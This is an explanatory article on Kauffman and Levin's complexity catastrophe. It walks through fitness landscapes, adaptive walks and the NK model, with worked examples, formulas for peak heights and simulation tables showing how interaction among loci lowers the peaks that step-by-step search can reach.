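# The Complexity Catastrophe in Evolutionary Search

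## What is a fitness landscape, and what does the complexity catastrophe claim?

The complexity catastrophe is a proposed limit on what mutation and selection can achieve in systems with many interdependent parts, such as the genes of an organism or the amino acids of a protein. The theoretical biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin described it in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (1987), and Kauffman later named it. They argued that as such a system grows, the best versions that step-by-step improvement can reach fall closer to average, until they are hardly better than a version picked at random. Their argument treats evolution as a search across a landscape of hills and valleys, a picture that was by then half a century old.

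### Wright's hills

The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the fitness landscape for a genetics congress in 1932. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) recounts that his mentor, E. M. East, feared biologists would not follow the mathematics without illustrations. Geneticists then knew of some 400 mutations in the fruit fly and guessed that higher organisms had a thousand genes or more. Even with cautious assumptions, Wright calculated about 10^1000 possible combinations of gene variants, far more than there are particles in the universe, so any species occupies a tiny fraction of them. To show how the combinations connect, he drew a series of polyhedra. The largest had 32 corners, one for each combination of five genes with two variants each, and each corner was one change away from five others and two changes away from ten.

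He then flattened all this into a contour map, where height shows how well a combination of genes works. Wright expected many peaks, because a variant that helps in one combination will often harm in another. *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (Skipper and Dietrich, 2012) gives his estimate of their number as 10^800. Selection carries a species up the nearest peak and keeps it there, although "there may be innumerable other peaks which are higher" across the valleys. For Wright, the problem of evolution was how a species gets from a lower peak to a higher one. His answer was the "shifting balance", in which a species splits into small, partly isolated groups. Chance lets one group drift down through a valley, selection takes it up a higher peak, and its descendants spread.

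The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher disputed this worry in a letter of 1931. He argued that a landscape with more dimensions should have fewer stable peaks, in which case ordinary selection and mutation would be enough. Pigliucci asks why a species on a middling peak has a problem, since selection may only remove what fails to survive. Wright's biographer, William Provine, objected that gene combinations can't form a smooth surface, because there is nothing between one combination and the next. His objection is valid against the contour map, but it doesn't apply to the version Kauffman and Levin used, which consists only of separate points.

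### Strings, neighbours and peaks

In this version, a genotype is a string of N letters that specifies the state of every part of a system. Each position in the string is a locus, and the letters that can appear there are its alleles. With two alleles per locus, 0 and 1, there are 2^N genotypes. Two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. A genotype has relatively few neighbours even when the number of possible genotypes is enormous. In Kauffman and Levin's example, a chain of 50 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has 20^50 possible versions, but each version has only 19 × 50 = 950 neighbours.

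A fitness landscape assigns a fitness value to every genotype. A peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, and the highest peak is the global peak. Which genotypes are peaks depends on what counts as one mutation. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A tour that no two-city swap can shorten may still get shorter when four cities are rearranged at once. Such a tour is a peak if a mutation is a two-city swap, but not if a mutation can rearrange four cities.

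Landscapes have several peaks because of epistasis, where the effect of a mutation depends on the alleles at other loci. Mild epistasis changes only the size of the effect, while sign epistasis changes its direction, so a mutation that helps alongside some alleles harms alongside others. When two mutations do this to each other, biologists call it reciprocal sign epistasis. Similarly, replacing only a lock or only its key leaves a pair that doesn't work, but replacing both may give a better pair. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) credits Poelwijk and colleagues with the result that every landscape with more than one peak contains at least one such pair of mutations. However, a landscape can have many of these pairs and still have a single peak. The more a landscape departs from one smooth hill, the more rugged biologists call it. They often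 measure ruggedness by counting peaks, but there is no agreed scale.

### The adaptive walk

Although a real population holds many genotypes at once, one can treat it as a single point climbing a hill if selection is strong and mutation is rare. A new mutant then either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next important mutant appears. Harmful mutants die out. Helpful ones sometimes die out by chance while they are still few, but once their numbers pass a rough threshold, they spread quickly through the population. The population therefore consists of one genotype nearly all the time and occasionally jumps to a fitter neighbour.

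The resulting series of jumps is an adaptive walk. Each step is a single mutation that raises fitness, and the walk ends at a peak. In a random adaptive walk, every fitter neighbour is equally likely to come next, while a greedy walk always moves to the fittest neighbour. An accessible path is a series of single mutations that each raise fitness, and a peak's adaptive basin is the set of genotypes that have an accessible path to it.

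The walk leaves out sex, so two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals never come together. It also assumes a fixed landscape, whereas Kauffman and Levin concede that real environments change and that a genotype's fitness can depend on how common it is. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, adds that the approximation suits long-established biological populations better than it suits evolutionary algorithms, the computer programs that solve problems by mutating and selecting candidate solutions. Those programs usually start from random candidates and spend much of their running time far from the settled state the walk assumes.

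### The NK model

To ask what happens as a system grows, one needs a whole family of landscapes, with one dial for size and another for how much the parts interact. Kauffman supplied it in the NK model. There are N loci with two alleles each. Every locus makes a contribution to fitness, and that contribution depends on its own allele and on the alleles at K other loci, its partners. The fitness of a genotype is the average of the contributions:

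F = (1/N) × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

Here fᵢ is the contribution of locus i. It depends on K + 1 letters, so its values are listed in a table with 2^(K+1) entries, one for each combination. Kauffman filled these tables with independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The partners of a locus can be picked at random, or they can be its nearest neighbours along the string, with the ends of the string joined to form a ring.

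A case with N = 3 and K = 1 is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose locus 1's partner is locus 2, locus 2's is locus 3, and locus 3's is locus 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Locus | Partner | Own 0, partner 0 | Own 0, partner 1 | Own 1, partner 0 | Own 1, partner 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

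For the genotype 100, locus 1 has allele 1 and its partner has 0, which gives 0.2. Locus 2 has 0 and its partner has 0, which gives 0.8. Locus 3 has 0 and its partner has 1, which gives 0.3. The average is 1.3/3, or 0.43. The same sum for all eight genotypes gives the full landscape:

| Genotype | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | none: a peak |
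| 001 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 000, 011, 101 |
| 010 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 000, 110 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 100, 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.77 | none: the global peak |

The landscape has two peaks, 000 and 111, and the average fitness of its eight genotypes is 0.47. A population at 100 can reach either peak. If it takes the fitter of its two options, it moves to 000 and stops there, at 0.60, while the less fit option, 110, leads to the global peak at 111. So even with three loci, always taking the fittest step doesn't guarantee reaching the highest peak.

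The tables show the cause. When 100 mutates to 110, the contribution of locus 2 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the contribution of locus 1, which depends on locus 2, rises from 0.2 to 0.9. A mutation changes the contribution of its own locus and of every locus that depends on it, and some of these contributions may rise while others fall. Loci 1 and 2 also show reciprocal sign epistasis. Starting from 000, mutating either one alone lowers fitness, but each mutation raises fitness once the other is present.

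At K = 0 there are no such conflicts. Each locus has one allele that is better regardless of the rest of the string, so there is one peak, and every walk reaches it by correcting wrong letters one at a time. A random starting genotype has about half its letters wrong, so the average walk takes N/2 steps.

At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every contribution depends on the whole string. Any mutation replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so a genotype's fitness cannot be used to predict the fitness of its neighbours. This uncorrelated landscape is also called the house of cards, because changing one card brings down the whole structure. At intermediate values of K, a mutation redraws K + 1 contributions on average and leaves the rest unchanged, so the modeller can control how similar neighbours are in fitness by choosing K.

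### The two limits of 1987

The 1987 paper contains neither the NK formula nor the phrase "complexity catastrophe". It uses the letters N and K for a different model, of gene networks in which each of N genes responds to K others. Altenberg traces "complexity catastrophe" to Kauffman's 1993 writing, where it means that when K = N − 1, the fitness of the peak that a walk reaches from a random start falls toward the average fitness of all genotypes as N increases. That average is 0.5 when the contributions are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

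Kauffman and Levin had already stated that result in more general terms, as one of two limits on selection. Under this limit, the peaks within a population's reach become more typical of the whole space as the system becomes more complex. Walks end at mediocre peaks because outstanding genotypes become rare faster than the number of neighbours grows. Good genotypes still exist, and walks do not get stuck sooner; on the uncorrelated landscape they get slightly longer. The result depends on measuring fitness on a fixed scale, as the 1/N in the formula does, so that adding parts does not by itself add fitness. It also depends on how fitness is spread over the space, and Kauffman and Levin state explicitly that suitably correlated landscapes escape it.

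Their other limit is on a population's ability to stay on a peak it has reached. Mutation keeps damaging genotypes, and selection has to remove the damage. As the number of parts grows, each part contributes less to overall fitness, so selection on it weakens, while the mutation rate per part stays the same. Beyond some number of parts, selection can no longer keep the population on the peak. Kauffman and Levin present this as an old result of population genetics and claim only the lowering of the peaks as new.

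They argued from the two limits that some of the order in living things may persist "because selection is unable to avoid it", and not because selection built it. Random gene networks in which each gene has few inputs tend to settle into a small number of stable patterns of activity, and Kauffman had long argued that these patterns resemble the cell types of real organisms. Such order may persist if selection cannot move a complex system far from the average of its kind. The argument needs the limits to hold for real gene networks, which the uncorrelated landscape alone cannot establish.

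### Four ways for size to defeat evolution

People who argue that evolution can't handle large systems often mean different failures, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. The three-locus landscape has a small version of each failure.

The complexity catastrophe is the claim that in large systems, nearly all the peaks a population can reach have low fitness. A population at 000, for example, is stuck at a fitness of 0.60 because no single mutation improves it, although another genotype has a fitness of 0.77.

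Mutation pressure can lower a population's fitness even after the population has found the best genotype. At 111, any single copying error lowers fitness by at least 0.23, so selection removes the errors easily. If the same total fitness were spread over thousands of loci, most errors would lower fitness too little for selection to remove them.

Long waits arise when an improvement needs several mutations at once. From 000, only the triple mutant 111 is fitter, and even the double mutants are worse, at 0.53, 0.40 and 0.33. If each letter miscopies independently once in a million births, a triple mutant appears about once in 10^18 births. The problems of long waits and low peaks overlap, since a population that can wait long enough is not strictly stuck. But population size and mutation rate now matter a great deal, whereas neither is part of the bare adaptive walk.

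An uphill path to a peak can be long even when no valley blocks the way. The genotype 001 differs from 111 by only two letters, but fitness also rises at every step of the four-step route 001, 101, 100, 110, 111, which changes the third letter and later changes it back. On a large landscape, such detours might become so long that a population keeps improving forever without reaching a peak, which is nearly the opposite of being trapped on one.

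The remedies therefore differ, and they can conflict. A higher mutation rate shortens the wait for a triple mutant but makes it harder for the population to stay on the peak the mutant reaches.

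## Why do reachable peaks sink toward the average when fitness is random?

On the uncorrelated landscape, the fitness of every genotype is an independent random draw. The number of peaks and the length of a random adaptive walk depend only on the order of the fitness values, so they are the same for any distribution. But the height of the peaks depends on the values themselves, and the complexity catastrophe occurs because those values bunch together as N grows.

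### Counting the peaks

A genotype is a peak if it is the fittest of a group of N + 1: itself and its N neighbours. Their fitness values are independent draws from one distribution, so each member of the group is equally likely to have the largest. The probability of being a peak is therefore 1/(N + 1), and a landscape of 2^N genotypes has on average

2^N / (N + 1)

peaks. With 10 loci, about 93 of the 1,024 genotypes are peaks. With 100 loci there are about 10^28 peaks. If double mutations also count as single moves, a peak has to beat about N²/2 more neighbours, but at N = 100 that still leaves more than 10^26 peaks. Kauffman and Levin concluded that for any small, fixed number of simultaneous mutations, the number of peaks grows almost as fast as the number of genotypes.

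Nearly all of these peaks rank near the top of all genotypes by fitness. A genotype that is fitter than a fraction x of all genotypes has a probability of about x^N of being fitter than all N of its neighbours, and therefore a peak. At N = 1,000, a genotype that is fitter than 99% of the others has about one chance in 23,000 of being a peak, while one that is fitter than 99.9% has about a 37% chance.

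### How far a walk gets

Suppose each genotype has N loci with two alleles per locus, and a random adaptive walk starts from the least fit genotype. All N of its neighbours are fitter, and the first step lands, on average, halfway up the fitness ranking. About half of the new neighbours are fitter still, and the next step covers about half of the remaining distance. The number of fitter neighbours roughly halves with each step, until about one is left after log₂ N steps. Kauffman and Levin put the average length of the walk at no more than log₂(N − 1), which is about ten steps for 1,000 loci and twenty for a million.

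They called this an upper bound because it treats every step as an average one. Macken and Perelson in 1989 and Flyvbjerg and Lautrup in 1992 analyzed the walk without that simplification. Seetharaman and Jain (2014), in *Length of adaptive walk on uncorrelated and correlated fitness landscapes*, give the average for large N as ln N + 1.099 steps, or 8.0 for 1,000 loci and 14.9 for a million. The results differ because each step multiplies the fraction of fitter genotypes by a random number between 0 and 1. That number averages 1/2, but a few very small ones shorten the walk more than the large ones lengthen it. Over many steps, the fraction typically shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) per step, so the walk's length grows as ln N instead of log₂ N. A walk from a random genotype is one step shorter than a walk from the least fit genotype, whose first step lands on a random genotype.

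The length also depends on how the walk chooses among fitter neighbours. A greedy walk takes e − 1, or about 1.72, steps on average, however large N becomes. In *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, Nowak and Krug (2015) also simulated a "reluctant" walk, which always takes the smallest available improvement and needed about N/2 steps. Real populations lie between greedy and random, since a mutant with a larger advantage is more likely to spread. Neidhart and Krug (2011) showed in *Adaptive Walks and Extreme Value Theory* that the length of this kind of walk still grows with the logarithm of the number of beneficial mutations available at the start. The multiplier depends on the upper tail of the fitness distribution. If the chance of spreading is proportional to the advantage, Seetharaman and Jain's formula gives about (2/3) ln N steps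 for uniform fitness values and (1/2) ln N for exponential ones.

Kauffman and Levin compared their walk length with data on antibodies. During an immune response, cells mutate the gene for the part of the antibody that binds the invader, and those whose antibodies bind more tightly multiply faster. This stretch of DNA has roughly 1,000 one-letter neighbours, so they expected about ten improvements. The antibodies had six to eight changes, and Kauffman and Levin attributed the gap to antibodies starting out better than the worst possible. The corrected formula gives eight steps from the worst possible start and seven from a random one, which fits the data without that explanation. However, this is weak evidence that antibody landscapes are uncorrelated, because walk length grows only with the logarithm of the number of neighbours. With 300 neighbours the formula would give about six steps,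 and with 3,000 about eight.

### Where a walk stops

Although their lengths differ greatly, these walks end at similar ranks. A walk continues as long as its current genotype is likely to have a fitter neighbour, so it tends to stop when the fraction of fitter genotypes falls to about 1/N. Nowak and Krug calculated this fraction for large N. On average it is 0.62/N where a random walk ends and 0.40/N where a greedy walk ends, compared with 1/(N + 2) for a peak picked at random. Random and greedy walks therefore find somewhat better peaks than a random pick would, and greedy walks do best. The reluctant walk takes more steps but ends at a typical peak.

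With 100 loci, a random walk ends in about the top 0.6% of genotypes, and with 1,000 loci, in about the top 0.06%. Larger systems reach better ranks, and the catastrophe appears only when one converts those ranks into fitness.

### From rank to fitness

In the NK model, a genotype's fitness is the average of N independent random contributions, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each contribution has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so fitness has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(12N). By the central limit theorem, when N is large, fitness approximately follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which gets narrower as N grows. At N = 1,000, the standard deviation is only 0.009, so about two-thirds of all genotypes have a fitness between 0.491 and 0.509, and even a genotype fitter than nearly all others is barely above the mean.

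Kauffman and Levin made the point with a simpler landscape. They gave each genotype a different random string of N zeros and ones and took the fraction of ones as its fitness. With 100 loci, about 1.8% of genotypes score above 0.60. A genotype at 0.60 therefore has, on average, about two fitter neighbours, so a walk that gets there will probably continue. With 1,000 loci, each genotype has ten times as many neighbours, but only about one genotype in ten billion scores above 0.60. A genotype at that height is almost certainly a peak, but a walk that examines a few thousand genotypes has almost no chance of finding it.

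A formula for the height of a typical peak follows from the same reasoning. The largest of n independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. A peak is the largest of N + 1 draws, and here σ² = 1/(12N). Drossel, in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, combines the two:

typical peak ≈ 1/2 + √( ln(N + 1) / (6N) )

Inside the square root, the numerator grows logarithmically, because more neighbours mean more chances of a good one. The denominator grows faster, in proportion to N, because averaging narrows the whole distribution. The fraction therefore shrinks toward zero as N increases.

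| N | Expected number of peaks | Typical peak, by the formula | Average end of a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93 | 0.700 | 0.665 |
| 100 | 10^28 | 0.588 | 0.578 |
| 1,000 | 10^298 | 0.534 | 0.531 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^301,024 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

The formula is rough when N is small. For 11 draws, it places the largest 2.19 standard deviations above the mean, but the largest is actually 1.59 above on average, so a typical peak at N = 10 is nearer 0.645 than 0.700. The last column uses a more careful conversion from rank to fitness by Nowak and Krug, who found that it closely matched simulated walks. At a million loci the choice of method hardly matters, because even a walk that ends at a genotype fitter than all but about one in 1.6 million finishes only 0.0014 above the mean.

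More searching helps little. If a population with 1,000 loci climbed from a million random starts and kept the best peak it found, that peak would be the best of about a billion draws. The formula gives a fitness of 0.56 for that peak, compared with 0.53 for a single climb.

### The best genotype does not sink

Kauffman and Levin's own landscape contains a genotype with a fitness of exactly 1 at every size, because they used each string of zeros and ones once and one of the strings is all ones. The uncorrelated NK model has no such guarantee, but its global peak stays high too. The global peak is the largest of 2^N draws, and a walk sees only a small multiple of N. Suppose each contribution comes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so that their average has a standard deviation of 1/√N. With n = 2^N, the lead of the global peak over the mean is

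√(2 ln 2^N) / √N = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18

The logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so it exactly cancels the narrowing. The best genotype therefore stays about 1.18 single-locus standard deviations above the mean however many loci there are, while a reachable peak's height above the mean, about √(2 ln N / N), shrinks toward zero. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, proved that 1.18 is the exact limit for the best genotype, including when K is any fixed fraction of N. For Kauffman's uniform contributions, the limit is a fitness of about 0.815.

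Outstanding genotypes are also numerous. Chen and Tang proved that the number of genotypes close to the maximum grows exponentially with N, even counting only genotypes that differ from each other at about half their loci. On an uncorrelated Gaussian landscape with 1,000 loci, about 10^47 genotypes come within 0.1 of the 1.18 limit. But there are about 10^301 genotypes in total, so a random genotype has about one chance in 10^254 of being one of them. A walk from a random start examines about 8,000 genotypes before it stops, and a genotype's fitness doesn't indicate whether a better one is nearby.

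The global peak need not sink as K rises, although older accounts say it does. At K = 0 each locus has only two possible contributions, and the better of two uniform random numbers averages 2/3. At higher K each locus has 2^(K+1) possible contributions, and a genotype that compromises among so many can be fitter than one with the better of two at every locus. Newman and Palmer's 1999 review, *Models of Extinction*, argues that the global peak must be lower when K is large than at K = 0 because no genotype can give every gene its best contribution. The genes can't all have their best contribution at once, but that doesn't mean the peak must be lower. Drossel also reports, from Kauffman's simulations of adaptive walks, that the highest peaks get lower as K rises, but those simulations show only the peaks that the walks reached.

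Skellett, Cairns and colleagues (2005), in *Maximally rugged NK landscapes contain the highest peaks*, showed that the expected height of the global peak rises with K even as the average height of all peaks falls. Walks on the smooth landscape at K = 0 all end at its single peak, which has a fitness of about 0.67. The most rugged landscape has a higher global peak, about 0.82 when N is large, but walks on it stop near 0.5. The complexity catastrophe therefore concerns the peaks that step-by-step search can find.

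### What happens if fitness is a sum?

Kauffman and Levin's result requires a fixed fitness scale and a fitness distribution whose upper tail is thin enough that good genotypes become rare faster than the number of neighbours grows. Dividing the sum of the contributions by N fixes the scale. Without that division, a typical peak exceeds the mean by √(N ln(N + 1)/6), which grows with N, as the middle column below shows. The last column is for a landscape where each whole genotype gets a single uniform random number between 0 and 1 as its fitness.

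| N | Lead of a typical peak over the mean, summed fitness | Mean peak height, one uniform value per genotype |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,517 | 0.999999 |

The right scale depends on the system. A sum makes sense if each new part brings its own benefit, as when a new enzyme lets a cell use another food. An average makes sense if the parts share one task whose total value is fixed, so that each part matters less as their number grows.

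The population still falls far short of the best genotype when fitness is summed instead of averaged. With 1,000 loci, the mean of the summed fitness is 500, a typical peak is at about 534 and the global peak is at about 815. The population gains 34 points out of a possible 315, or 11%. With a million loci, it gains 0.5% of what is possible. Averaging gives the same percentages because it divides both the actual and possible gains by N. So whether reachable peaks approach the mean depends on the scale, but on either scale the population achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as N grows. On a smooth landscape with K = 0, by comparison, the possible summed gain is N/6, or about 167 points for 1,000 loci, and the population achieves all of it.

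### What happens with other distributions?

If each genotype's fitness is instead a single uniform random number, the number of peaks and the length of random walks stay exactly the same, because they depend only on how genotypes rank. The peaks are higher, though, because each is the largest of N + 1 uniform numbers, which averages (N + 1)/(N + 2). With 1,000 loci, a typical peak is fitter than about 99.9% of genotypes on either landscape. That rank corresponds to a fitness of 0.999 when the values are uniform, and about 0.53 when they are averages of 1,000 contributions.

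This difference arises because averaging in the NK model narrows the fitness distribution as the system grows. Peaks approach the mean only if the distribution narrows, so the Gaussian's thin tail alone isn't enough. Seetharaman and Jain give the height of a typical peak for several distributions that stay the same as N grows. For a uniform distribution it is about 1 − 1/N, for an exponential one it is ln N, and for a power law whose tail falls with the square of fitness it is 2(√N − 1). All three increase with N.

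With uniform values, reachable peaks approach the fitness of the best genotype as N grows, because fitness has a ceiling and many genotypes lie just below it. With exponential values, reachable peaks also rise as N grows, but the fitness of the best genotype rises much faster. At N = 1,000, the global peak has a fitness of about 693, while a typical peak has a fitness of 6.9.

Averaging can also fail to narrow the distribution enough for the catastrophe to occur. Suppose individual contributions have a heavy tail, so that the chance of one exceeding y falls as y^(−a), with a greater than 1. The average of N contributions is then far above the mean mostly when a single contribution is about N times larger than usual. Any of the N contributions could be the large one, so the chance of this is proportional to N × N^(−a), or N^(1−a). The catastrophe occurs only if this chance falls faster than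 1/N, which requires a to be greater than 2. The same condition gives the contributions a finite variance, which the central limit theorem requires. If a is between 1 and 2, reachable peaks move away from the mean as the system grows, because walks can find genotypes in which one locus makes a very large contribution.

Experiments don't settle which case applies to living things. According to Seetharaman and Jain, experimenters have found bounded, exponential and power-law tails in the distribution of beneficial mutations' effects, most often exponential ones. But these experiments measured mutations in existing organisms, and the catastrophe depends on how the distribution of fitness over all genotypes changes as a system gains parts. We can't infer that from a single organism's mutations.

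Simulations show that the effect of adding neighbours depends on the distribution of fitness values. Srivastava and colleagues ran random adaptive walks on uncorrelated landscapes with either Gaussian or uniform fitness values, and measured how far below the global peak the walks ended. They increased the dimension of the landscape by adding alleles at each locus, which, like adding loci, gives every genotype more neighbours. As alleles were added, the walks ended further below the global peak with Gaussian values, rescaled so that the worst genotype scored 0 and the best scored 1, but closer to it with uniform values. Each genotype's fitness was a single draw, so averaging played no part in the Gaussian result. Extra alleles multiply the genotypes faster than the neighbours, so the gap between the best Gaussian value and the values a walk can find widens. Uniform values have a fixed upper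 limit, and walks get closer to it when each genotype has more neighbours.

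## How much interaction between parts does the catastrophe need?

As N grows, reachable peaks fall toward a height of 1/2 if K = N − 1, but the single peak at K = 0 keeps its average height of 2/3. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether K grows with N.

### The simulations of 1989

In *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes And Its Application to Maturation*, Kauffman and Weinberger (1989) ran random adaptive walks at many combinations of N and K. For each combination, they generated 100 landscapes and started one walk on each from a random genotype. They did this once with each locus's partners beside it on a ring and once with partners picked at random. For random partners, the table gives the average height of the peaks where the walks ended, followed by the average number of steps in parentheses. The last entry in each column is for K = N − 1.

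| K | N = 16 | N = 24 | N = 48 | N = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 (8.6) | 0.66 (12.6) | 0.66 (24.3) | 0.66 (48.8) |
| 2 | 0.71 (8.1) | 0.71 (12.5) | 0.71 (26.5) | 0.71 (46.9) |
| 4 | 0.71 (7.3) | 0.71 (10.9) | 0.72 (22.9) | 0.72 (44.5) |
| 8 | 0.69 (5.3) | 0.69 (8.0) | 0.70 (17.0) | 0.71 (34.7) |
| 16 | 0.65 (3.3) | 0.65 (4.8) | 0.67 (10.1) | 0.68 (21.6) |
| 24 | | 0.63 (3.5) | 0.65 (7.4) | 0.66 (16.0) |
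| 48 | | | 0.60 (3.9) | 0.62 (9.3) |
| 96 | | | | 0.58 (5.1) |

Along any row, K stays the same while N grows, and the peaks don't get lower. The catastrophe appears along the diagonal, where K = N − 1 and the peak heights fall from 0.65 to 0.58 as N grows. They also fall when K is only a sixth of N, from 0.71 at 24 loci to 0.70 at 48 and 0.68 at 96. Kauffman and Weinberger concluded that increasing K in proportion to N is enough to cause the decline. They called it "a kind of complexity catastrophe" in 1989, though Altenberg traces the phrase to a 1993 work.

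Down a column, the peaks first get higher and then lower. With 96 loci, walks reach higher peaks at K = 4 than at K = 0, although the landscape has many more peaks to get stuck on. So having many peaks doesn't by itself make the reachable ones poor. In separate counts for 16 loci, Kauffman and Weinberger found about 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8.

They also reported that it hardly matters whether partners are adjacent or random, but it seems to matter in their own results. With 96 loci and K = 8, walks reached 0.71 with random partners and 0.68 with adjacent ones, a gap about ten times the sampling error. Nowak and Krug later simulated landscapes with 256 loci and found the same ordering at every intermediate K. Walks climbed highest with random partners, followed by adjacent partners, and then by separate blocks of loci that interact only within their own block.

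### Why size alone does no harm

Mathematicians have since proved the pattern in the table's rows for landscapes with a fixed K and adjacent partners. Evans and Steinsaltz, and independently Durrett and Limic in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (2003), showed that the number of peaks grows exponentially with N, while the height of a typical peak approaches a constant.

Durrett and Limic's argument is easiest to follow at K = 1, where each locus's contribution depends on its own allele and on the next locus, so changing one locus affects only two contributions. At some loci, which Durrett and Limic call cut points, one allele is better whichever alleles the two neighbouring loci have, so every peak must have that allele there. The best choices between two cut points therefore don't depend on anything outside that stretch. The chance that a locus is a cut point doesn't depend on N, so lengthening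 the genotype adds stretches without making them longer. A population can then improve each stretch as well as it could in a small system. The total height is a sum over many stretches, so the average per locus varies little, and most peaks on a large landscape have about the same height.

Evans and Steinsaltz calculated exact values at K = 1 for contributions with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. Each added locus multiplies the expected number of peaks by about 1.125. As the number of loci grows, the average height of the peaks, pooled over all landscapes, tends to 1.617 per locus, and the height of the global peak tends to 1.785. At any large number of loci, a typical peak therefore has 79% of the global peak's gain over the mean. It is higher than the single peak at K = 0, which averages 1.5 per locus.

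The number of peaks varies widely between landscapes of the same kind. In 1,000 simulated landscapes with 96 loci and K = 1, Durrett and Limic found between 128 and about 30 million peaks. One landscape with 256 loci had about 70 trillion. Typical peaks in that landscape differed from the global peak at 40 to 75 loci, whereas two random genotypes differ at about 128. Kauffman had already noticed that peaks cluster around the global peak, and named the pattern the Massif Central, after the French highlands. Peaks cluster because they all share the same alleles at the cut points, and a peak almost as high as the global peak must also have the best combination of alleles in almost every stretch between them.

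Peaks cluster less as K rises. In *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes*, Østman, Hintze and Adami (2010) examined all 1,048,576 genotypes of landscapes with 20 loci, calculating fitness as the geometric mean of the loci's contributions instead of the usual average. At K = 2, the landscapes had about 98 peaks, which were closer together than random genotypes would be. At K = 4, they had about 720, spaced almost randomly, although the highest peaks still clustered.

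### How high are the peaks at a given K?

Suppose the loci form separate blocks of K + 1, and each contribution depends on every locus in its own block. Each block is then a small uncorrelated landscape, and a genotype is a peak if each of its blocks is one. As on that landscape, more loci per block mean more draws to choose from but a narrower distribution. The first effect wins at the start: the average peak rises from 0.667 at K = 0 to 0.675 at K = 1. For large K, narrowing wins. The formula for a typical peak on the uncorrelated landscape applies to each block, with K + 1 in place of N:

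typical peak ≈ 1/2 + √( ln(K + 1) / (6(K + 1)) )

The formula no longer depends on N. It gives 0.67 at K = 16, 0.65 at K = 24 and 0.62 at K = 48. These values are close to the 0.68, 0.66 and 0.62 that Kauffman and Weinberger found with 96 loci, even though their loci didn't form blocks.

Weinberger had derived the same dependence on K, a lead over the mean proportional to √(ln K / K), in 1991 for Gaussian contributions and overlapping partners. Durrett and Limic explain why the number of peaks limits their height. If contributions have a standard deviation of 1, about 2^N × e^(−Nh²/2) genotypes exceed the mean by more than h per locus. By Weinberger's count, there are about 2^N × e^(−N ln K / K) peaks. Once h exceeds √(2 ln K / K), the peaks outnumber the genotypes above h, so most peaks must be lower than h.

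Whether a genotype is fitter than a given neighbour depends on the K + 1 contributions that the mutation changes. Weinberger's count, however, replaced the sum of each such group with the average sum across the whole genotype, without proving that the variation between groups could be ignored. Limic and Pemantle (2004), in *More Rigorous Results on the Kauffman-Levin Model of Evolution*, supplied a proof for Gaussian contributions and adjacent partners. The chance that a genotype is a peak is roughly K^(−N/K) when K is large.

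The choice of partners matters, although Weinberger claimed it didn't. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, found that with random partners the exponent doubles to −2N/K when K is large but still a small fraction of N. Random partners therefore produce far fewer peaks. They also calculated that a typical peak's lead with random partners is 2√(ln K / K), about 1.4 times the lead with adjacent partners, which fits the longer, higher walks in the simulations. But the lead still shrinks to zero as K grows, so random partners delay the catastrophe but don't prevent it.

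Because peak height depends on K and not on N, the catastrophe doesn't require K to grow in proportion to N. If K grows without limit, typical peaks will eventually fall to the mean, at a pace that depends on how fast K grows. By the formula above, a fully connected system has typical peaks at 0.53 once it has 1,000 loci. If K grows as the square root of N, typical peaks fall to that height at a million loci. If K grows as log₂ N, they don't fall that far until the system has about 10^301 loci, and at a million loci they are still near 0.66.

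### When each part depends on a fixed share of the others

In the next case, K is a fixed fraction α of N. Limic and Pemantle considered large values of K biologically reasonable, and cited Kauffman's model of antibodies, with K = 40 and N = 122. That value of K is an indirect estimate, because Kauffman and Weinberger chose it to make the length of walks match one number, the six to eight steps seen in maturing antibodies.

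Limic and Pemantle's formula implies that the chance of being a peak is then of order N^(−1/α). (Chen and Tang give the exponent as −α, which agrees only at α = 1.) Blocks explain the exponent. With α = 1/2, there are two blocks of N/2 loci, and a genotype must be a peak in both. The chance of that is about (2/N)². With 1,000 loci, one genotype in 250,000 is a peak, compared with one in 1,001 on the uncorrelated landscape. At α = 1/10, the chance is one in 10^20, which still leaves about 10^281 peaks.

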